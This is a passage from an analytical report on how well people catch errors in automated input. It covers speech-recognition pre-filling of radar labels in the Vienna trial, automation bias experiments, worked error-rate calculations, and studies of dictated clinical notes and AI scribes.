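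The difference between constant and changing reliability is harder to apply to pre-filling. It was the experiment's main comparison, and the constant-reliability group included people whose automated routine was poor, so the experiment does not prove that good automation makes its users careless, though people often cite it as proof. The reliability of pre-filling is probably constant. Recognition accuracy varied a lot between the Vienna controllers, but each of them presumably had software of roughly the same quality all day. The Vienna runs also lasted only 35 minutes. If complacency takes about 20 minutes to develop, as it did in the experiment, a full shift could produce more of it than the Vienna trial did.

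### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias, a related problem, is relying on a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing information oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the machine fails to report a problem and the person misses it too. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it. For a controller, overlooking a rejection is similar to an omission error, and leaving a wrong value in the label is similar to a commission error.

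*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target through eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if they did not respond.

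Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (The report also gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, which does not match the average of 2.44 missed.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

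The case against relying on human checks rests mainly on these figures, and the 1999 paper's abstract emphasizes that people performed better without the aid. But the NASA report also gives scores for all 100 events, and across those, people with the aid performed better.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that it did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
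| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | 6.00 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The 6.00 does not appear in the report, but the report's total is correct only if the group without the aid got full marks on the last six events. Giving them full marks seems fair, since they had no wrong instruction to follow. The standard was easier for the unannounced events than for the rest, because any response counted, even pressing the wrong button.

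The aid therefore reduced total errors by almost a third, from 16.3 to 11.3 per hundred events, but it also caused errors that students without it hardly ever made. Pre-filling had a similar effect in Vienna, where total errors fell but a larger share of the remaining errors were values that nobody had spoken.

The table also shows that the students added little as checkers. They dealt correctly with 5.64 of the aid's 12 failures, or 47%, which is close to the catch rate in Vienna. But they also made about five errors on events where the aid was right, so their final score of 88.67 was hardly better than the aid's own 88. This comparison is a little unfair to the students, because the aid could not press the buttons. Pre-filling, by contrast, enters the value itself, so a distracted controller does not lose the entries that the system got right.

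Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some students learned in training that they *could* check the aid's instructions, and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six. Neither the prompt nor a second person significantly affected either kind. Training about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but had no effect on omission errors. Participants who were told that they must check made an average of 3.31 commission errors, which was not significantly better than with normal training.

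The second person had to solve multiplication problems while helping to monitor, so a dedicated checker might still help. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a service provider can make checking reliable by requiring it in its procedures. It also suggests that training may help more with wrong values than with missing ones, since even the most explicit training did not help people notice what the aid had failed to announce.

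### Controllers with conflict detection aids

Students on a simplified simulator may not behave like professionals. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with an aid that detects conflicts, or predicted cases of two aircraft coming too close. The simulated traffic followed the Free Flight concept, in which pilots share responsibility for decisions about separation. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was imperfect, they detected one particular conflict better without it.

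Experienced people can evidently still miss what an aid misses. However, this result concerns a single conflict, so it is weak evidence of how often controllers would miss one in daily work or whether the aid would do more harm than good overall.

In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden came closer together than the rules allow in 2011 and 2012, although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers may face a trade-off between scanning the traffic for conflicts themselves and examining the potential conflicts that the tool presents. If so, even a tool that works properly takes up some attention. They describe the matter as far from resolved.

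### Why people miss the errors

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Both affect experts as well as novices. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects teams, and training or instructions do not reliably prevent it.

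Still, a missed error can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One explanation is that people miss faulty output because another task needs their attention. This best explains the results of Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993, because the problem disappeared when people had no other tasks. It also seems likely to be the main problem for controllers in heavy traffic. One puzzle is that the students in Skitka's first experiment checked less when they had the aid, yet their tracking did not improve and the work did not feel easier.

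In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a person who checks less usually suffers no consequences, because the machine is usually right. This encourages the person to check even less, until a failure interrupts the process. That would explain why complacency takes time to develop.

But people can trust a machine and still underestimate how well it performs. Skitka's students relied heavily on the aid, though they thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid made them more accurate or that it took over responsibility for the task (correlations between 0.44 and 0.66). These correlations come from 39 people and do not show what caused what. They suggest that a controller could know the software's error rate exactly and still treat the software as responsible for the label.

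People who rarely find errors become less ready to report one, even if they look just as carefully.

People may look at information without noticing what it says. Bainbridge's operators wrote down readings without taking them in. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss later experiments in which people looked at information that contradicted an aid and followed the aid anyway. Likewise, a controller's click to accept a label does not show that they read each value in it. A controller who has just said "two five zero" may also see 250 where the label shows 240. Eye tracking would not reveal this mistake, because the controller did look at the value.

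### How better software can lower the catch rate

Signal detection theory is a standard way to describe decisions based on uncertain impressions. Suppose a controller glances at each entry and gets an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong entries look more wrong on average, but a quick glance can mislead, so some correct entries look worse than some wrong ones. The controller has to decide how suspicious an entry must look before they intervene.

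The best cut-off depends on how common errors are. Let *p* be the share of entries that are wrong. To minimise the total cost of mistakes, the controller should intervene only if the impression is at least

(1 − *p*) / *p* × (cost of challenging a correct entry) / (cost of missing a wrong one)

times as likely to come from a wrong entry as from a correct one. As *p* falls, this ratio rises, so the controller needs stronger evidence before intervening.

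In this worked example, impressions follow two bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. The numbers are invented to show the effect.

| Wrong before checking | Catch rate | Wrong entries left per 1,000 | Correct entries challenged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 2% | 17% | 17 | 2 |

The catch rate is much lower with the better software, even though the controller's eyesight, effort and ability to tell right from wrong are the same in both rows. Yet the better software cuts the number of uncaught errors by more than two thirds. If missing a wrong entry is ten times as bad as challenging a correct one, the catch rates rise to 85% with the worse software and 58% with the better, leaving 15 and 8 errors per thousand entries.

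Complacency could make the catch rate fall further than this, because the controller may also stop looking. But if the software gets 2% of entries wrong and nobody checks them, the final error rate is still only 2%. The controllers in Vienna caught about half of the failures, so a system with half as many failures would leave no more errors than before even if they stopped checking altogether. The final error rate could exceed the software's own only if controllers changed correct entries into wrong ones, which is possible but unlikely to happen often with values they have just spoken.

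This is reassuring about how many errors remain, but less so about which ones. The software's own checks remove many of the absurd values that controllers would spot most easily. The errors that get through are plausible, such as a neighbouring flight level or a similar callsign. Controllers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors simply because the remaining ones are harder to see.

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove bad monitoring, and the same arithmetic supports them. Looking at one thing means not looking at another, so a sensible person checks a reliable source less often than an unreliable one and therefore sometimes misses a failure. To call this complacency, researchers would first have to work out how often the person should have looked.

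This is a fair criticism of how people use the word. A controller who leaves a speed entry unchecked while watching two converging aircraft may be right to do so. Skitka's students are harder to defend this way. They followed most of the wrong instructions even though a glance at a gauge or map on the same screen would have shown the mistake, and not looking didn't make their tracking more accurate. A wrong label is also just as wrong if the controller had a good reason not to check it. The objection changes who is to blame and how to fix the problem, but it does not make the check more reliable.

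### When imperfect aids still help

Even though people check automation poorly, imperfect automation helps them on average if it is reliable enough. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined 35 results from 20 studies of aids that help people judge the state of a system. The benefit rose steadily with the aid's reliability. Below a reliability of about 70%, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability also mattered more when workload was high, presumably because busy people depend on the aid more.

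Skitka's first experiment fits this pattern. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, and the students who had it did better overall. The Vienna system's recognition rate was also well above 70%.

The 70% figure is not a suitable safety standard for pre-filling, because it is an average over many different tasks and the consequences of a failure differ between them. If an aid misses a fault, a person who is still looking for faults is no worse off than without the aid. A wrong entry in a radar label, however, gives the controller extra work. In the Thales trial that extra work was too much, even though the software recognised well over 70% of some controllers' commands. The trial suggests that pre-filling needs a stricter standard than the 70% rule, and the developers' own safety requirements set one.

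In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to study what happens as machines take over more of a task. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also made people worse at dealing with failures and less aware of the situation. The harm was greatest when automation moved from helping people understand a situation to choosing or carrying out the action.

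Pre-filling is hard to place on this scale. The controller still makes every decision about the traffic and speaks every clearance, which puts pre-filling at the harmless end. But the software enters the value, and the entry stands unless the controller objects, which is a high degree of automation for the clerical part of the job. The meta-analysis would then predict roughly what happened in Vienna, where labels were better on the whole and controllers had less work but responded poorly to the system's failures.

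Supporters and critics of human checking often cite different parts of this result. The gain in routine performance matters most if all errors are about equally serious, but the weaker response to failures could outweigh it if a few rare errors are far worse than the rest. An average benefit above some level of reliability does not establish whether radar label errors are about equally serious or a few are far worse.

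### People checking AI output

Most of these experiments used simple automation from the 1990s and 2000s. More recent experiments, mostly outside aviation, ask people to check output they believe comes from AI. One of these involved a task fairly close to checking a pre-filled value.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves so that they could plant errors. Only the last seven tables counted for the results, and four of their values were wrong.

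The workers caught 82% of errors such as one digit mistaken for another, about 77% of errors where the value came from the wrong year or category in the table, and only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. The first kind resembles a misrecognised altitude and the second a value in the wrong aircraft's label, but the third has no close equivalent in pre-filling.

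The workers caught about 80% of the wrong digits, much better than the half that controllers caught in Vienna. That is expected, because errors were common and the workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each table with no aircraft to look after. Even in these conditions, they missed nearly one wrong digit in five. They also spent as long on tables they judged wrongly as on those they judged correctly, so looking at the screen for longer may not be enough.

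Beck and colleagues also made the first three values all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well the workers checked the remaining seven. Three examples may be too few to affect trust, or people may already have a settled view of AI. Workers with a more favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect, though it was only £0.75.

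Workers who had to type the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong let more wrong values through than workers who only had to mark it. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly better. Controllers who reject a pre-filled entry always have to supply the correct value, and they probably seldom reject a correct entry. The extra effort might therefore lead them to miss more errors without much reduction in wrong rejections to make up for it.

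*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants first made their own identification and then saw an AI recommendation. They dropped their own answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of cases in one sample and 9.0% in the other. The experiment did not cover omission errors, because participants could correct an answer only after seeing a recommendation.

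These rates are far lower than in Skitka's study, where students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the order of events may explain part of the difference. Someone who has already committed to an answer can compare the machine's output with it, and controllers are in that position with every clearance.

### How checking a spoken value differs from detecting a conflict

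Much of the evidence about controllers concerns conflict detection, which is harder than checking a label. To find a conflict, a controller has to compare the positions, altitudes and speeds of many aircraft and predict where they will be in a few minutes, with no cue for when to look or which pair matters. To check a pre-filled value, the controller has to compare one number with another that they said a few seconds ago, and they normally know which label to look at. Each clearance is also a reminder to check. Controllers should therefore catch a larger share of wrong values than of conflicts that an aid has missed.

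In practice, some of these advantages fade quickly. The controller must remember the value while listening to the pilot's reply and planning the next clearance. Once the system has automatically accepted the value, it looks like any other entry, so the controller must also remember that they have not checked it.

The advantage also depends on the kind of failure, and is greatest when a wrong value appears in the right label. A rejection is closer to the unannounced events that Skitka's students missed and that training did not help them notice. To find a value beside the wrong aircraft, a controller may have to search the whole screen, much as when looking for a conflict.

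Controllers working without automation are also not equally good at detecting conflicts and keeping labels complete. Detecting conflicts is the core of their profession, so an aid that weakens it puts a valuable skill at risk. In Vienna, however, controllers did rather badly at keeping labels complete by hand. The experiments on monitoring give good reason to expect that controllers will miss many of the software's errors, but this makes pre-filling worse than manual entry only if the software makes enough errors.

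## How good the checking has to be

How good the checking has to be depends on how often the software fails and on how many errors controllers leave when they enter everything by hand, so even poor checking can be enough.

### The residual error rate

When controllers speak commands that belong in the label, the software enters a share *a* of them incorrectly or not at all. In Vienna, *a* was 7.5%, so 75 of every 1,000 commands would start out wrong or missing. The controller catches a share *c* of these. If *c* is 50%, 37 or 38 errors remain.

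Controllers can also spoil a correct entry, for example by picking the neighbouring value from a menu. Let *s* be the share of correct entries they spoil. The residual error rate is then

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*s*

With *a* at 7.5%, *c* at 50% and *s* at 1%, this gives 3.75% + 0.93%, or about 4.7%.

In Vienna *s* must have been smaller than that. Controllers entered a new value in a cell with the mouse only 126 times in all the pre-filling runs, and most of those clicks were presumably corrections. Even if a fifth of the clicks were mistakes, *s* would be only 0.4%. *s* can be much higher when nothing happens until the person acts, as with Skitka's students, who made errors on nearly 6% of the events on which the aid was right.

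### The catch rate needed to match manual entry

Let *m* be the residual error rate with manual entry. Pre-filling does equally well when the expression above equals *m*, which happens at a catch rate of

*c* = 1 − *m*/*a* + *s*(1 − *a*)/*a*

If *s* is zero, the required catch rate is 1 − *m*/*a*. When *a* is 7.5%, each percentage point of *s* raises that rate by about 12 points, because there are about 12 correct entries that could be spoiled for every wrong one to catch.

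The table gives the required catch rate when *s* is zero. The columns for manual entry are the first Vienna count (11.6%), the recount (7.0%), the recount without headings and transitions (4.6%), and a hypothetical centre whose controllers keep their labels almost perfect (1%).

| Software fails on | *m* = 11.6% | *m* = 7.0% | *m* = 4.6% | *m* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (the limit in the safety requirements) | 23% | 53% | 69% | 93% |
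| 7.5% (Vienna) | none | 6% | 39% | 87% |
| 6.6% (Vienna after bug fixes) | none | none | 30% | 85% |

On the first count, controllers did not need to catch any failures, but on the recount they needed to catch about one in sixteen (6%, using the unrounded manual rate of 7.04%). At the nearly perfect centre, they would have to catch seven out of eight.

The top row shows that a system can meet the safety requirements and still fail on almost 15% of commands. Controllers would then have to catch more than half of the failures just to match the manual result in the recount. The Vienna system did well because it was much better than required.

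An average also hides large differences between speakers. In the trial's validation report, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.100-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR-TRL6 TVALR* (2023), recognition rates in the runs with pre-filling ranged from 77.5% to 99.7%. In 17 of those 24 runs the software failed on less than 7.0% of commands, so its unchecked output would have matched average manual entry. The six clearly worse runs all came from three of the twelve controllers. Assuming an average manual error rate, one of these three would have had to catch 60% of the failures in medium traffic and 69% in heavy traffic to match manual entry. A service provider that looks only at the average could therefore introduce a system that makes labels less accurate for a quarter of its staff.

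### The catch rate in Vienna

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues put the catch rate at 50%, but the other published figures give different answers.

Working backwards from the residual error rate gives a somewhat higher catch rate. If the software failed on 7.5% of commands and 3.4% remained wrong or missing, controllers caught 54% of the failures. With the recount's 3.1%, they caught 59%.

The rate appears much lower when estimated from mouse clicks. Controllers clicked to enter a new value 126 times and left 198 errors. If each new value corrected one error, they caught 126 out of 324, or 39%.

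These results can't all describe the same thing. A failure rate of 7.5% means about 479 failures in 6,384 commands. If 198 errors remained, 281 failures disappeared, but there were only 126 clicks to remove them. Several things probably account for the other 155:

- The click count leaves out clicks that only cleared a cell. A controller who removed a value from the wrong aircraft's label therefore does not appear in it.
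- Controllers sometimes repeated a clearance because the simulation pilot had not responded or had asked them to. The software then had another chance to get it right.
- Some recognition failures do no damage to the label. If the software takes "climb" for a general altitude command, it scores a failure but may still enter the right flight level.
- The recount excuses certain missing headings and altitudes, but the 7.5% still includes them.

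The last three make the estimates of 54% and 59% too high as measures of human checking, while the first makes 39% too low.

The failure rate covers only commands that somebody spoke, but 68 of the 198 remaining errors were added entries, which nobody spoke. Excluding the added entries raises the estimate based on the residual rate to 73% and the one based on clicks to 49%. "About half" is a fair summary, but it is a rough estimate.

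Helmke and colleagues tracked the software's failures more directly in their trials with simulation pilots. In April 2024 the software made 283 errors in the commands it sent to the pilots' screens. The pilots corrected at least 206 of them (73%), within 30 seconds if the software had produced some output and within 60 seconds if it had produced none. Simulation pilots would probably do better than controllers, because entering clearances is their main job.

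In the same series, an accidentally wrong audio setting reduced the recognition rate to about 50% in March 2024, compared with 80% in April. The pilots left 9% of commands wrong in March and 4% in April. Helmke and colleagues say this strongly suggests that over-trust did not cause the remaining errors, since the pilots knew in March that the software was unreliable and still left more errors. But the share of commands left wrong cannot support that argument by itself, because it rises whenever the software gets worse. A better test is the share of recognition failures that were corrected, which was roughly 82% in March and 80% in April. (These figures are higher than the 73% because they include recognition failures that did not affect the pilots' screens.) Since the two rates are similar, the conclusion may well be right, at least for people who have to handle every command anyway.

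The lowest estimate of the controllers' catch rate is 39%, far above the 6% they needed on the recount. Without headings and transitions, they needed 39%, the same as the lowest estimate. But 2.9% of the remaining cells were wrong or missing with pre-filling, against 4.6% by mouse, so the true catch rate was probably higher than the estimate from clicks.

The recognition rates in Helmke and Ohneiser's volume allow the same calculation for each cell. The results are approximate because the rates are rounded to whole percentages and average slightly below 92.5%.

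| Cell | Software fails on | Catch rate needed | Catch rate implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 5% | 29% | 66% |
| Speed | 11% | 30% | 85% |
| Heading | 6% | none | 57% |
| Waypoint | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| Transition | 12% | none | 34% |
| Rate of descent | 26% | 8% | 64% |
| Approach clearance and frequency | 8% | 77% | 55% |

Differences in checking may explain why speed entries improved so much and waypoint entries did not. Controllers dealt with most of the speed failures but fewer than half of the waypoint failures. Better speech recognition would help with both kinds of entry, but better checking could help at least as much with waypoints.

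Controllers seem to have caught a fairly ordinary share of the failures in approach clearances and frequency changes, despite the hidden line in the label. But they made very few errors (1.8%) when they entered these commands by hand, so an ordinary catch rate was not enough to make pre-filling safer.

### Wrong values and absent ones

The 7.5% consists of wrong commands (2.4%) and commands for which the software entered nothing (about 5.1%). A single catch rate does not distinguish between them. The table shows two hypothetical ways to arrive at a catch rate of 55%.

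| Wrong ones caught | Absent ones caught | Wrong ones left per 1,000 commands | Absent ones left per 1,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 2 | 31 |
| 30% | 67% | 17 | 17 |

The residual error rate is about 3.4% in both rows, but the second leaves seven times as many wrong entries on the screen.

There are good reasons to expect something like the first row. An empty cell doesn't attract attention the way a purple value does. In the April trial with simulation pilots, the most serious remaining errors were 23 missing flight levels, compared with five wrong ones. In most of the 23 cases, the software had output no flight level and the pilot failed to enter one.

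The Vienna figures are less clear. Of 6,384 commands, about 153 (2.4%) produced wrong outputs and about 326 (5.1%) produced none. The errors left at the end included 68 added entries and at most about five wrong values. If all of these came from wrong outputs, controllers caught about 52% of the wrong outputs and dealt with about 62% of the absent ones. But the mouse runs had 65 added entries without any speech recognition, so some of the 68 probably weren't caused by the software, and the 52% is likely too low. Controllers seem to have been very good at spotting a wrong value in the cell they expected to change, but much worse at spotting a value where none belonged.

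The missing commands are more troubling when compared with manual entry. Controllers using a mouse left 6% of entries missing. When the software left a command out, they apparently failed to add it in 38% of cases, though this was the same task they had previously done routinely. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues list manual entry "as in current operations" as the fallback when the software recognises nothing, but controllers do this much less reliably than when they enter everything themselves.

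This also limits how much a centre can gain by watching the purple values. If controllers noticed none of the absent commands, they could still match the 7.0% manual rate by catching a fifth of the wrong ones. But they could not match a manual rate of 4.6% even if they caught every wrong one, because the absent commands alone would come to 5.1%.

### Weighting errors by harm

So far every error has counted the same, but an added entry may do *h* times as much harm as a missing one. On the recount, the harm per command is then (380 + 65*h*)/6,317 by mouse and (130 + 68*h*)/6,384 with pre-filling. The harm is lower with pre-filling unless *h* exceeds about 110.

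This large margin could change greatly with a few more or fewer added entries, because it comes from dividing a large difference by a tiny one. Pre-filling left 250 fewer missing entries and three more added ones. If the mouse runs had produced 60 added entries instead of 65, *h* would fall to about 35. If the pre-filling runs had produced 63 instead of 68, no value of *h* would cancel the gain.

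Chance alone typically shifts a count of rare events by about its square root, so the difference of three between 65 and 68 has a standard error of nearly 12. The true difference could easily be zero, or as large as 26, in which case *h* would be about 10. The uncertainty is larger still because errors by the same controller are not fully independent.

The answer also depends on which cells one includes:

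| Cells | Fewer missing per 1,000 commands | More added per 1,000 commands | Break-even *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39.8 | 0.4 | 110 |
| All except heading and transition | 18.0 | 0.7 | 25 |
| Altitude | 20.1 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Heading | 100.8 | 6.9 | 15 |
| Waypoint | 18.7 | 21.3 | 0.9 |

For altitude, pre-filling loses its advantage if an added entry is just ten times as harmful as the other kind of error, though this estimate rests on only 15 added entries with pre-filling and 11 without. For waypoints, pre-filling does slightly worse even when both kinds of error are weighted equally. For speed, both kinds of error fell with pre-filling, so it does better under any weighting.

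The recount works against pre-filling here by classing wrong values as missing, although they mislead readers much as added entries do. The mouse runs contained perhaps several dozen wrong values, compared with about five in the pre-filling runs. Giving these the same weight as added entries would probably remove the break-even point, so the figure of 100 should not be quoted as a safety margin. It still suggests that added entries would have to be a good deal worse than missing ones to change the overall result. How much worse they are depends on the particular clearances and traffic.

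### When the software and the controller fail together

The software fails on 7.5% of commands, and controllers working by mouse leave 7.0% wrong. If these failures were independent, both would occur on only 0.5% of commands. Controllers checking pre-filled entries actually left 3.1% wrong, six times as much.

Reliability engineers know that the failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if whatever defeats one does not also make the other more likely to fail. The formula for the residual error rate therefore requires *c* to be the catch rate for the software's actual errors. A catch rate taken from a test with planted errors, or averaged over quiet and busy periods, gives the wrong answer.

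Suppose half of the commands come in quiet periods, when the software fails on 5% and the controller catches 70% of the failures. The other half come in busy periods, when the software fails on 10% and the controller catches 40%. The residual rates are 1.5% and 6%, which average 3.75%. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average share missed gives only 3.4%. In general,

average of *a*(1 − *c*) = average *a* × average (1 − *c*) + covariance of *a* and (1 − *c*)

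The covariance is positive when the software fails most in the conditions in which people check worst.

Differences in traffic probably did little to link recognition errors with missed checks in Vienna. The recognition rate for full commands was 92.7% in medium traffic and 91.7% in heavy traffic. Even if controllers had caught 70% of the errors in medium traffic and only 40% in heavy traffic, treating recognition errors and missed checks as independent would have understated the rate of errors left after checking by less than 0.1 percentage points. Heavy traffic also makes manual entry worse, and the overall advantage of pre-filling was statistically at least as clear in the heavy runs as in the medium ones.

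Differences between speakers could matter more, because the software's failure rate varied so much between controllers. The covariance is positive if the controllers for whom it fails most often are also overloaded by corrections, but it could be negative if they learn to distrust the software and check more carefully.

Unclear speech affects checking by simulation pilots and controllers differently. In the trials of Helmke and colleagues, the software often failed on waypoint names that were not in its training data, and simulation pilots new to the airspace did not understand those names either. Controllers know which waypoint they meant, even if they pronounced it badly. They are likely to miss the software's errors on unclear speech mainly when something such as haste or fatigue affects both their speech and their checking.

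Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues looked for common causes of failure in command prediction, word recognition and the extraction of meaning. Their published analysis leaves out the possibility that the controller could fail for the same reason as the software. This is a gap because the controller is the main safeguard against the software's mistakes.

### From label errors to accident risk

Residual error rates are measured per command, but aviation safety targets are usually set per flight hour. The pre-filling runs lasted 14 hours, with about 21 aircraft on the callsign list at a time, which gives roughly 290 flight hours. The 198 remaining errors therefore amount to about 0.7 per flight hour, compared with about 1.5 for manual entry.

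In the risk scheme that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues used, a hazard that can cause a "significant incident" may occur no more than once in 1,000 flight hours. If every label error were such a hazard, pre-filling would exceed that limit by a factor of about 700. Pre-filling passed because a workshop of three controllers, the system's designers and safety experts judged that these errors have no significant effect on safety, and hazards in that class have no numerical limit. Manual entry would exceed the limit by even more, and controllers work with it every day, so the workshop's judgement is plausible for an ordinary label error. That everyday use is much weaker evidence about the rare error that coincides with a conflict.

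Accident risk depends on the number of errors multiplied by the average chance that an error contributes to an accident. In the recount, manual entry left 2.3 times as many errors per command as pre-filling. Pre-filling would therefore be more dangerous if its remaining errors were, on average, more than 2.3 times as likely to contribute to an accident as those left after manual entry.

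## What medicine and data entry show about checking prepared input

Most of the evidence that checked entries beat manual ones in air traffic control comes from one trial. Hospitals and offices have longer experience with having people check entries prepared by software or by someone else. A few researchers in those settings have counted the errors in unaided work, in the prepared input and in what remained after the check. Some found fewer errors after the check than in unaided work, and others found more. Differences between the tasks help explain why.

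### Dictated clinical notes

The closest medical counterpart to the Vienna count is *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). It covers 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers replayed each recording at different speeds to make their own transcript, then compared all three versions with that transcript.

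| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader understood the note and so affect the patient's care.

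By these totals, the transcriptionists removed 94% of the software's errors, and the physicians removed 29% of those that remained. For clinically significant errors, the shares were 91% and 49%. These are net figures, because people also add mistakes while editing. The physicians' job was harder in one respect, because the transcriptionists had already removed the obvious nonsense. The 49% is close to the controllers' catch rate in Vienna, but it is based on only 41 errors. The physicians also typically signed almost a day after the text came back, when they had probably forgotten exactly what they had dictated.

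Some physicians seem not to have read the notes at all. Transcriptionists mark an unintelligible word with a row of question marks and underscores for the physician to fill in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant. Physicians also missed less visible omissions. One dictated oxycodone every four hours "PRN" (as needed), but the software dropped "PRN" and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. Omissions made up 35% of errors in the software's output and 41% in the signed notes, so checking was slightly less effective at removing omissions than other errors.

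In an earlier study, the same team found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, so the signed dictations were a little more accurate than typing, as far as two separate studies can be compared. But the transcriptionists made nearly all of the corrections. The software's output had 7.4 errors per 100 words, so a physician checking it alone would have to catch 94% of them to match typing, about the same share as the transcriptionists caught. Physicians would surely catch more than 29% of the raw errors, since many are absurd, but catching 94% would be hard with patients waiting.

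The researchers' own checking missed errors too. Two annotators independently marked errors in a sample of 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, even though they had a reference transcript to compare against and no other task.

### Speech or keyboard in the emergency department

In *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) tested speech recognition without a transcriptionist. Thirty-five emergency physicians from four Sydney hospitals completed standard tasks in a commercial electronic record, some with keyboard and mouse and some with speech recognition. In a simple task they assigned themselves to a patient and wrote an assessment. In a complex one they looked up vital signs, added a diagnosis, placed an order and wrote a discharge note.

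The study repeated an experiment that the team had published in 2017 with poor results for speech. ECRI's *Has Speech Recognition Software Advanced Enough for Safe Use with the EHR* (2017) reports that tasks in the first experiment took 18.1% longer with speech. The team suspected faults in how the speech software connected to the record, so they fixed what they could and tried again. Simple tasks now took the same time with or without speech, but complex tasks still took 17% longer with it, and the errors hardly changed.

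| Errors, leaving out typing slips | Keyboard and mouse | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 32 | 138 |
| Of which could cause major harm | 13 | 50 |
| Second experiment | 26 | 137 |
| Of which could cause major harm | 9 | 43 |

Here people checking machine output did much worse than people working by hand, but the result doesn't show how well speech recognition works in general. The physicians used speech to navigate the record as well as to dictate, and Hodgson and colleagues attribute 98 of the 137 speech errors in the second experiment to the technology, including the way the two programs worked together. Without those errors, the comparison would be roughly 40 errors with speech against 25 by hand. Their list of error types also includes some that the physician noticed and corrected, so the totals overstate how many errors stayed in the record.

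Still, several of the faults would be familiar to a controller. Text went into the wrong field, commands did not finish, and in the first experiment some entries went to the wrong patient. The second experiment, run after the fixes, had no wrong-patient errors. Records made with speech also had more omissions, 21 against 3, and all 21 were in the simple tasks. The software dates from 2016 at the latest, and today's would recognise more words correctly, but that alone wouldn't stop a command from taking the user to the wrong chart.

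### Notes and messages that AI drafts

Newer systems, called "AI scribes", write the note from audio of the whole consultation. They have to select what matters as well as recognise what people said, so they can make more kinds of error than a dictation system or one that pre-fills radar labels.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, most of them in August 2026. AI models instructed to reject every doubtful case confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 unsigned notes. Two clinicians checked samples and upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. Many errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the products also recorded what patients had said by telephone as physical examination findings.

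The 31.3% depends heavily on the counting rules. When the researchers replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one and changed nothing else, the reviewing model confirmed 79.0% of suspected errors instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a confirmed error. As with the two Vienna counts, error rates are hard to compare unless the researchers counted in the same way.

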